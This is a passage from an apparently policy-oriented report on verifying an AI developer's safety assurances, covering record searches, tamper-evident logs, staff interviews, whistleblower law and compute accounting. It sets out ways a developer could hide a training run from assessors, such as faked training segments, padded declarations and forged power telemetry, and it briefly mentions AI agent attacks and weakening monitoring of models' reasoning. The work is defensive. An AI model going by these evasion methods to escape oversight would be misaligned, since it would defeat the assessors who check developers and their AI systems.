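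AI tools could change this calculation, although METR and Redwood rated the judgement of the AI agents they used at OpenAI well below that of human researchers. A tool with poor judgement may still be useful if it can read every document. If only one of the 200,000 documents were revealing, a tool that recognised such documents 30% of the time would have a 30% chance of finding it, compared with 2.5% for a person who read 5,000 and never missed. If the tool also flagged 1% of harmless documents, the assessor would have about 2,000 to check by hand. If there were 20 revealing documents, the tool would almost certainly find at least one, provided its mistakes were independent. But they may not be, and it could miss all 20 for the same reason, such as a code name it did not recognise.

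### Knowing that nothing is missing

These figures all assume that the 200,000 documents are the whole set. If the developer has left out the channel where its leaders discuss the restart, the assessor will not find a directive sent in that channel, however many documents they read. This is the hardest problem in searching records, because a set with one channel removed can look complete.

Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by changing where they start. To check that the sales in a company's accounts happened, an auditor can pick entries from the accounts and look for the matching delivery notes. This won't uncover sales missing from the accounts. To find those, the auditor has to start with the delivery notes and look for each one in the accounts.

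The AI assessor also needs sources outside the set to check whether records are missing. The staff list shows whose mailboxes should be there, and invoices from software suppliers show which messaging services the company pays for. Calendars show when the leadership met, so the assessor can ask for the minutes of each meeting. Ticket numbers usually run in sequence, so a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 needs an explanation, as does a reply without the message it answers.

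The assessor can also search for something that should be there, such as the 1 March order for engineers to stop the run. If the search does not find it, either the search is faulty or the order never went out. The assessor can also check message counts. An executive who usually sends 60 messages a day but sent four on 20 March may have moved to another channel, or may have been on a long flight.

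Searching the company's live systems is safer for the assessor than relying on a copy the company has prepared. But those systems may contain no trace of a group chat on the executives' own phones. The assessor can ask the leaders to list in writing every service they use for work. If a work chat on an unlisted service were discovered later, the assessor would know the list was false, though perhaps too late to prevent a restart.

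Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. After searching records, an assessor might report finding no directive for an unapproved restart in five named systems, among 12 named people, up to 25 March. That finding would lapse if the leaders began using a sixth system.

### What tamper-evident records prove

Even a complete set of records is of little use if somebody rewrote it shortly before the search. A *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, helps to detect this. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

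If the developer sends the assessor the fingerprint of its restart plan on 1 March, it makes a *cryptographic commitment* to that text without revealing it. When the assessor later reads the plan, they can recalculate the fingerprint. A match shows that the developer had this exact text by 1 March. If the document is short or predictable, the developer should add a random string before calculating the fingerprint, so that the assessor can't guess the contents by trying likely versions.

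A log can link many records in this way. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who alters or removes an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. Someone outside the company has to hold a recent fingerprint, or the developer could rebuild the log from the altered entry onwards. The date the outsider received the fingerprint also reliably shows that the entries it covers existed by then, whereas a date the developer typed in proves much less.

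These methods show that nobody altered a record after a certain time, but not that the record was true or that no other record exists. The developer could keep two sets of minutes and log only the one it was willing to show. It could also commit to two contradictory plans and later reveal whichever suited it, unless the agreement required it to reveal both.

A log can still make a changed plan harder to hide. Suppose the March developer has to log its restart plan every week. After 20 March, its leaders must either log the new plan, which the assessor can read, or log the old one again. Logging the old one would create a false record that they cannot later withdraw, and anyone who finds the directive could prove it was false.

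The log is more useful still if the developer sets its scheduling software to refuse any large job that the log doesn't authorise. A directive kept out of the log would then not be enough to restart the run by normal means. An administrator could bypass the software, and the assessor would then need logs from the chips themselves to notice.

### Spoken orders, deleted messages and legal advice

A spoken order leaves no written record, but the person who receives it usually has to ask others for help, and one of them may write something down. The assessor can look for messages that begin "as discussed" and for work that nobody seems to have requested. The developer can also tell its engineers that an instruction to restart is valid only in writing. An engineer who receives a spoken order then has a good reason to ask for an email.

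Many companies delete chat messages automatically, for ordinary reasons such as privacy and cost. If the March developer deletes them after three days, the message of 20 March will be gone before the assessor looks on 25 March. The assessor should ask the developer on 1 March to suspend deletion for everyone with authority over the run. Backups, recipients' copies or a system's record of deletions may still show that a deleted message existed. If an executive turns on disappearing messages on 19 March, the assessor should ask why, although the reason may be personal.

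Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence, but an assessor who works by agreement has only the remedies in that agreement. The agreement should therefore at least allow the assessor to report that records were missing.

Legal privilege is harder to work around. Anthropic excludes privileged material from METR's access, and other developers will presumably want the same. In American law, privilege generally covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to obtain or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Copying in a lawyer does not normally make an executive's business order privileged. The assessor should therefore still be able to read the directive of 20 March, even if the discussion of its legal risks is withheld. If the developer and the assessor disagree, an independent lawyer could read the disputed documents and tell the assessor only which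 ones are privileged. The developer may object even to this, because showing privileged material to an outsider can forfeit its protection in later lawsuits.

### Greg Brockman's notes in *Musk v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over records it would not agree to give an assessor. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, sued it over its move away from being a nonprofit. His lawyers obtained the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, through discovery, which requires parties to a lawsuit to share relevant material. Mint's *The secret diary that Has spilled into the Musk vs. OpenAI feud* reports that the journal ran to hundreds of pages and that the public did not know it existed until January 2026.

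Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, pointed to two communications from 2017 when she refused to dismiss Musk's fraud allegations. In September, Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, emailed Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote privately: "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The judge sent the case to trial without finding that anyone had lied. The email is also a weaker example of an assurance than a public announcement would be, because it was a private message to a donor from someone other than Brockman.

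OpenAI published longer extracts the next day in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It explained that Musk had demanded that Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, "commit" to the nonprofit on his terms, which included two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit for some time. They considered the demand but never accepted it, because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then create a for-profit company without him. On this reading, Brockman was working out how to avoid giving a false assurance. OpenAI also says Musk knew that the two men preferred a B-corp.

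The longer text supports part of this account. Brockman listed several options, including a well-funded nonprofit, and Sutskever had said he could be happy with one. They had not yet decided, so this was a preference rather than a plan they had approved or were preparing. One line is still awkward for OpenAI, because Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit. Musk's court filing quoted the line but cut its last words, "just without him". Brockman was imagining a future dispute, so even the full line does not prove that he had already misled Musk. OpenAI's own version also has a marked omission in the middle, so an assessor has good reason to ask for whole documents.

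This material did not settle what the leaders had intended. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no document had provided conclusive proof, and quoted the judge as saying that the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Sam Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, relaying a report by The Verge). This is one person's account of a conversation. An assessor could test it by asking for any record of the clearance, which OpenAI might withhold as legal advice, and for the safety board's list of the models it had reviewed.

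On 18 May 2026, the advisory jury found after about two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors who found the claim late were not to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary. Musk said he would appeal but had not filed a notice of appeal when that commentary appeared, sometime after 10 August. Competition claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's own counterclaims were still pending. The first phase of the case ended more than eight years after Brockman wrote his notes, without a ruling on whether they contradicted anything OpenAI had told Musk.

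### Planning off the record

When OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman whom he had written the journal for, he answered, "Myself." He would presumably have written less frankly if he had expected Musk's lawyers to read it. Other executives may decide to keep sensitive plans out of writing, and regular inspections could lead them to do so sooner. Honest companies would be harmed too, because people there might stop recording their doubts about safety.

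Internal records are more likely to reveal preparations for a change than the decision to make it. Large projects need written coordination, since dozens of engineers cannot reliably get thousands of chips ready for the right date by word of mouth. Telling them all to write nothing down would also alert them that something was wrong. The decision, however, may leave no trace until the leaders need to involve the first engineer.

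The chance that a search detects a gap is roughly the share of gaps that leave something in writing, times the chance that the set of records includes it, times the chance that the assessor finds and recognises it. If these are 70%, 80% and 90%, the search detects about half of all gaps, and a clean result lowers a 10% chance of a gap to about 5.3%. If inspection makes leaders so cautious that only 40% of gaps leave anything in writing, the search detects about 29%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.3%. This is still a larger reduction than the signed letter gave.

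How much warning the assessor gets depends on how long the preparations take. If they take ten days, written records of preparations for a restart on 14 April have to begin by 4 April. An assessor who searches every week would reach them by 11 April at the latest, three days before the restart. If the developer finished its preparations in advance, a weekly search could easily come too late, and the only timely warning might be a call from an engineer who has just received the order to restart.

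## What staff can reveal, and what keeps them silent

An engineer who has just received the order to restart may know something that no searched record contains. Staff can repeat a spoken order, explain an odd ticket, say that "Heron" is the restart under another name, or describe what they expect to be doing next week.

Some OpenAI staff apparently knew about a serious weakness before outsiders did. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), twenty US House Democrats wrote to the company on 29 October 2026. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

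The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the California attorney general's allegation that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight. No court has tested that allegation. If both accounts are right, an assessor who had spoken to either employee before July could have learned that the assurance was doubtful without reading any logs.

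### Interviewing for a changed plan

The assessor should choose the interviewees, using the staff list and the records of who can start, fund or schedule a run. A manager who chooses them will tend to send loyal, well-briefed people, even if the manager has nothing to hide. Interviewing some employees who have no obvious connection with the run also helps to protect sources. If the assessor asks the leadership about a directive after speaking to 20 people, rather than just one, the leadership cannot easily tell who mentioned it.

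The conversation should take place without a manager or company observer, and preferably without an entry in the company calendar. Some people will still refuse to talk alone, and the assessor should not be quick to conclude that they are hiding something. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN weapons inspectors had the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but several scientists would speak only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. They had reason to fear their government whether or not it had weapons. The US government treated Iraq's obstruction of interviews as a sign of hidden weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion.

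Interviewees should not see the company's written answers beforehand, because they may repeat them out of loyalty or decide that their own memory must be wrong. The assessor should also withhold what the records have shown and begin with open questions, such as what the employee will be working on in April, which chips and colleagues they will have, and when their instructions last changed and who changed them. The assessor should also ask directly whether anyone has ordered a restart that does not wait for approval, because some employees will not volunteer a secret but will not lie about it either. That question can be left until last.

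Suppose three people at the March developer answer honestly on 25 March. An engineer says the saved weights have to be ready by 10 April. An infrastructure manager says the run has 8,000 chips from 14 April. A member of the safety team has not heard of any date and assumes that everything depends on the assessor's approval. Perhaps none of them has seen the directive, but together their accounts suggest a fixed restart date that the safety team does not know about. The assessor can then ask the infrastructure manager what will happen to the chips if approval has not arrived by 14 April.

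A disagreement about who may order the restart matters much more than a two-day disagreement about a date, because people often misremember dates. If everyone uses the same phrase, they have probably attended the same briefing, which may be innocent because companies often brief staff before an inspection.

### METR's interview at Anthropic

METR tried part of this method in 2025. After reading Anthropic's answers to its checklist about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR asked to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen those answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call in its Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations. By the time METR published its review in October, it had interviewed only one employee, and had noticed no substantial inconsistency between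 the company's answers and what that person believed.

METR could also approach employees who had not answered their employer's call. That permission was more impressive than the result, because people who answer such a call probably feel safe talking and may be less likely than their colleagues to know anything awkward.

A single volunteer can reveal a gap between a company's assurances and its plans, for example by naming a ticket that the assessor then finds. A volunteer who agrees with the company proves much less, because they may be sincere but uninformed. Anthropic had to revise its first answer about training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and an employee could sincerely have believed the original.

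An interview about plans would have similar limits. Suppose 40 employees work on the March developer's run, four of them know about the directive, and each of those four has a 50% chance of admitting it when asked, regardless of what the others do. One interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 5% chance of exposing the directive. If the chance of a gap was 10% beforehand, a clean interview lowers it to 9.5%, a smaller drop than the signed letter produced. Ten interviews have about a 42% chance of exposing the directive, and ten clean ones lower the chance of a gap to about 6.1%.

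### The arithmetic of secrecy

Employees can also come forward without an interview. It is tempting to assume that a large company cannot keep a secret because somebody will always talk. If *n* people know and each reports with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, the chance that at least one person reports is 23% if five people know the secret and 99.4% if a hundred do. The table compares this with two less reassuring assumptions. In the third column, half of all companies have a culture in which nobody reports, and in the other half each person has a 10% probability of reporting, so the average is still 5%. In the last column, leaders share the secret only with people who have a 1% probability of reporting.

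| People who know | Independent, 5% each | Nobody reports in half of companies, 10% each in the rest | Trusted people only, 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 18% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% | 63% |

In the third column, the chance that someone speaks up never exceeds 50%, however many people know. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that a developer has no gap. If one developer in ten has a gap, and a hundred people at each of those developers know about it, silence lowers the chance of a gap from 10% to about 0.07% under the independent calculation. If nobody would speak at half of companies, silence lowers it only to 5.3%.

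Employees sometimes act together. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Some may have signed because their colleagues had or because they had money at stake. Hiding a broken promise is very different from signing that letter, but the same pressures, along with loyalty, could keep many employees silent at once.

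A poor reporting channel can also keep staff silent. Transformer relayed a Washington Post report that the later investigation into Altman's removal gave employees no way to share relevant information confidentially.

Also, not everyone who helps carry out a plan knows that it contradicts the developer's assurance. A hundred engineers might prepare the March restart while only five understand that it will not wait for the assessor. The other 95 cannot report the contradiction because they have not noticed it. The developer could reduce this problem by showing all the engineers the exact assurance, including who may lift the stop.

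Even an employee who is willing to report may do so too late. If the 5% is each person's chance of speaking at any time in the next two years, the chance of a report before 14 April is much lower. Employees may want to consult a lawyer first, or wait to see whether the leadership corrects itself.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Wang managed safety programmes, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

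The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September, The Information had reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

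OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a 9 October statement by the company's research leaders, who said that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what any of the researchers had done. It said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the firings.

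The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave him, orally, was the way he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Balesni believed OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denies doing so. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. In a letter to the company's board and safety committees, the three wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

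Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

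Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Employers often keep their reasons private in such cases, and OpenAI may have a sound one. It also had good cause to search for a leak, since a detail of a model's design could be very valuable to a rival. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they make such a dispute harder to settle because they may delete evidence that would have cleared the researchers as well as evidence against them. Still, if his account is accurate, OpenAI made talking to METR part of his job and then dismissed him for how he did it, without saying what he had done wrong.

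Even if the dismissals were justified, the vagueness matters to an assessor because staff who do not know which conversation broke the rules may avoid all such conversations. CNBC (2026) quoted Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have a grievance against the company, and nobody has measured whether the vagueness keeps staff from speaking.

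Some staff will also remember the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also asked the company to keep its promise to embed assessors and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. But thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Published rules naming the permitted channels would be better evidence.

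Constantin reports that the House Democrats have since asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI did go ahead with outside assessors after the dismissals, announcing its four embedded assessments on 16 November.

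### When an assessor may publish what staff say

Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI gives a "formal attestation" (an official confirmation) or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

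There is a reasonable case for the rule. Employees misremember, repeat rumours and describe parts of the company they do not work in. A careful journalist would also look for a second source before reporting one person's account of a secret order. OpenAI might let staff speak more freely if it knew that a public report would not present a careless remark as fact. The rule also does little harm when an employee's remark leads to a record. If an engineer mentions a ticket to restore the saved weights and the assessor finds it, the assessor no longer needs the company's confirmation.

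But a spoken directive may leave no record. Suppose two employees at the March developer separately tell the assessor that the head of research ordered them not to wait for approval. Unless their matching accounts count as independent proof, the assessor can publish the finding only if the company confirms it. Leaders who are hiding the directive will refuse. They will also learn from the request what the assessor has heard and can probably guess who said it, particularly if the company has authorised each person the assessor may question, as at OpenAI.

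Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore valuable, but a refusal is hard to interpret. If a cautious legal department declined every attestation, readers would learn almost nothing from any single refusal. The assessor could make a refusal more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many the company gave.

The rule suits Apollo's task better than it would suit a search for changed plans. Apollo is studying whether models work against their developers, and it can check what staff say against code, training data and test results. For plans, a better rule would let the assessor publish a finding when two employees who have not conferred describe the same order, without naming them or giving details that identify them. Two people can still share a false rumour, so the assessor should ask each how they learned of the order. The company could add its denial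 to the report.

### What whistleblower law protects

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI later backed down. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the case to show a weakness in ordinary whistleblower law. The law protects people who report violations, but the risks that worried Kokotajlo and others were not illegal. The same problem arises when a company changes its plans, because it can usually abandon a promise without breaking a law.

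| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a changed plan before anyone has broken a law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Yes, if a breach of the Act is very likely to follow; no, if the new plan is lawful |
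| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Possibly, if the company has failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger |

SB 53 bars developers from punishing a protected employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not list outside assessors among those recipients, so an employee who tells METR about a directive has no clear protection under it. The developer could promise that protection in its agreement with the assessor.

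SB 53 probably doesn't protect the infrastructure engineer who receives the restart ticket at the March developer, since managing safety risks is not part of the job. California's general whistleblower law covers ordinary employees, but it too protects reports of broken laws and rules, and on 20 March the leadership has not obviously broken any. A safety employee might still be protected by showing reason to believe that the restart would be dangerous enough. When the company repeats its old assurance on 25 March, it arguably makes a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. An employee who reports the directive after that has a stronger claim to protection than one who reported it on 20 March, when a warning would have been more useful.

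Employees may not know whether their company has broken a law. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that its rules required extra safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers disputed this reading. An employee could hardly have settled that argument before deciding whether to speak up. But SB 53 and the EU directive both protect reports based on reasonable belief, even if the belief proves wrong.

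The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, so it can cover some evasions that follow the rule's wording. But its protection against dismissal works through the laws of member states and would do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

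The federal bill comes closest to covering changed plans, because it would protect reports of a failure to respond to danger as well as reports of broken federal laws. It would not protect reports that a company had merely broken its word. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Unless Congress passes it before the new members take office in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but the bill could still pass because it has supporters in both parties.

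### Rewards and false reports

Whistleblowers could be paid as well as protected from losses. Brundage and colleagues include bounties for whistleblowers in their highest level of audit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. That model is poorly suited to reports of changed plans, because an employee would receive nothing if the company had broken no law. Even 30% of the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53 would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked.

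A fund could instead pay a fixed sum for proof of a directive that contradicts a current assurance, whether or not the directive is illegal. The developer could pay into the fund in advance, and someone outside the company could decide on claims. If this raised each person's probability of reporting from 5% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five people reports would rise from 23% to 67%, again assuming that they decide independently. The chance would rise much less if the leadership told a sixth person and each person's probability stayed at 5%.

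Rewards would also attract mistaken and dishonest reports. An engineer may see preparations for a restart without knowing that the assessor approved it the previous day. A dismissed employee may want revenge, or somebody may forge a message to collect the money. Suppose 50 of 1,000 assurances each conceal a gap that five people know about. Without a reward, staff report about 11 of those gaps. If 1% of the 950 sound assurances also lead to a false report, there are about 10 false reports, and slightly more than half of all reports are right. With the reward, staff report about 34 of the gaps. But if false reports rise to 5% of the sound assurances, there are about 48 of them, and most reports are wrong.

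The reward would still expose three times as many gaps, so the extra checking may be worthwhile. The fund should pay only after the assessor has confirmed a report, and it should not penalise honest mistakes. The EU directive makes a similar distinction by requiring member states to penalise people who *knowingly* report false information. The assessor should also question the accused managers before publishing, without revealing who reported them. Reports that give a date and a number of chips are the easiest to check, because the assessor can compare them with what the data centre is doing.

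## Comparing computing use and spending with the stated plan

A large training run leaves traces even if the developer keeps it out of its meeting minutes, because the run needs chips and electricity. Thousands of chips exchange data for weeks. Engineers stay on call because some of the chips will fail, and the job regularly saves a copy of the model so that a failure doesn't destroy the work. If the developer rents the chips, the provider invoices it. Executives can't remove these traces by denying the run, though they may have an innocent explanation for them.

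The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large-scale compute is physical, so inspectors can find and count it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to observe.

### Compute accounting, step by step

*Compute accounting* means comparing all the work a developer's chips could have done with the work the developer has declared. The assessor first counts the chips, starting from purchase records, cloud contracts and suppliers' delivery lists. Touring the data centres is not enough, because the developer may not have disclosed all of them.

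The next step is to work out what the chips could have done:

work = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on a real job. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, and achieves 40% utilisation. In 14 days, the chips do about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The assessor then subtracts the declared work from the total. If declared work accounts for 95%, about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP remain to investigate. Crashed jobs, maintenance and undeclared small experiments may explain most of the remainder. But if all of it went to one hidden run that continued at the same rate, the run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days.

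This result is very sensitive to the utilisation figure. If the engineers achieve 50% while the assessor assumes 40%, the chips do 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the fortnight, of which the declared work accounts for 4.6 × 10^25. The true remainder is six times what the assessor calculated, enough for a hidden run to pass 10^25 FLOP in ten days.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, and describes three ways of handling this variation. In one, the assessor counts the hours that chips were active and credits each declared job only with the hours it would have needed if it had run efficiently. This makes it hard for a developer to hide a run by pretending that its declared jobs were inefficient, but it can cause false alarms. If an honest developer achieves 35% utilisation and the assessor believes 45% is possible, 22% of the developer's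 chip time will seem unexplained.

Another option is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used, but this is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, and because training often repeats calculations to avoid storing their results. In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026) found that if power readings were the only check, hidden work could exceed the machine's declared capacity. Re-running the declared work and adding other restrictions cut the possible hidden work to about 6% of that capacity. If the same 6% applied to the peak capacity of the 100,000 chips, a hidden run could still reach 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks.

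The remaining option is to check whether each chip's pattern of power use and data traffic fits the job the developer says it was doing.

All three approaches rely on the developer to declare its work honestly. A developer could inflate the list of declared work by claiming the same job twice or by padding its code with calculations it never ran. The remainder would then appear smaller even though the hidden run continued.

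### What the remainder means for legal thresholds

US Executive Order 14110 temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Kimpson and colleagues note. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. The table shows how long a hidden run on the example's 100,000 chips would take to reach each threshold.

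| Share of work unaccounted for | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 289 days | About 8 years |
| 5% | 58 days | 579 days |
| 20% | 14 days | 145 days |

An account that leaves 5% unexplained would therefore be fairly reassuring about the American figure but not about the European one.

However, these thresholds apply to a model's total training compute, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total. A hidden run that continues training an existing model therefore needs less additional compute to reach a threshold. If the March developer had already used 9 × 10^25 FLOP when it stopped, 5% of the chips could take the model past 10^26 FLOP in 58 days instead of 579.

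The developer could also break the March assurance long before any legal threshold matters. The restated assurance allows only test jobs of under an hour. If the developer owns the 100,000 chips in the example, a forbidden two-hour job on 8,000 of them would use about 0.05% of a fortnight's computing, which nobody would notice in a company-wide account. To detect the job, the assessor needs the logs for the stopped run and its saved weights.

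### The main ways to check what chips are doing

The methods in the next table come mainly from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | Possible now, if the developer lets inspectors in | It does not show what the chips compute, and it misses undeclared sites |
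| Activity logs | Which job ran on which chips, and when | Ordinary logs exist; logs that the developer cannot falsify need more secure hardware | The developer controls the software that writes ordinary logs |
| Re-running a sample | Whether declared work produces the declared result | Limited experiments and early pilots | It needs computers that both sides trust, and it does not reveal undeclared work |
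| Classifying by power or bandwidth | Whether chips appear to be training a model, answering users or idle | Tests on single chips and in simulation | A developer can disguise training, and other work can resemble it |
| Attestation by the chip | A signed record of the code, data and model used | Early versions are on sale | A developer that breaks the chip's security could forge the record |

Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research and development. They had in mind governments with large resources and a strong wish to cheat. A company has fewer resources, so a method that would fail against a government might be good enough for an assessor. But a company that owns its data centres has physical control of the chips, which makes many kinds of tampering easier.

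An assessor can check a training run by re-running a randomly chosen segment, meaning the training between two neighbouring saved versions of the model. A trusted computer starts from the earlier version, repeats the declared training and checks whether the result approximately matches the later one. If a developer had faked 10% of the segments and the check recognised every fake, testing 20 would have about an 88% chance of exposing at least one.

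A developer could fake the record in ways this test would miss. It could paste together parts of different runs, leaving only a few suspicious joins. It could also hide previously prepared weights in the data and have its "training" code copy them in. Requiring a random order for the training data blocks some of these tricks, but it doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it trains. The training that OpenAI paused in August 2026 was reinforcement learning.

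Devices on the network could record the data that chips exchange, which would also help expose work missing from the declarations. But a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second fills a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the devices can keep only samples. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the traffic instead. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text answers to users, but not for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Better methods for training across distant sites could weaken this protection.

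### Power measurements in 2026

The most concrete new evidence concerns power use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings that chips report about themselves to detect hidden training. Their data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, 40 workloads in which finished models produced answers, and 19 unrelated to AI. Accuracy averaged about 98% but fell to about 43% against the hardest disguise. A developer could also forge the readings, since its own software collects them.

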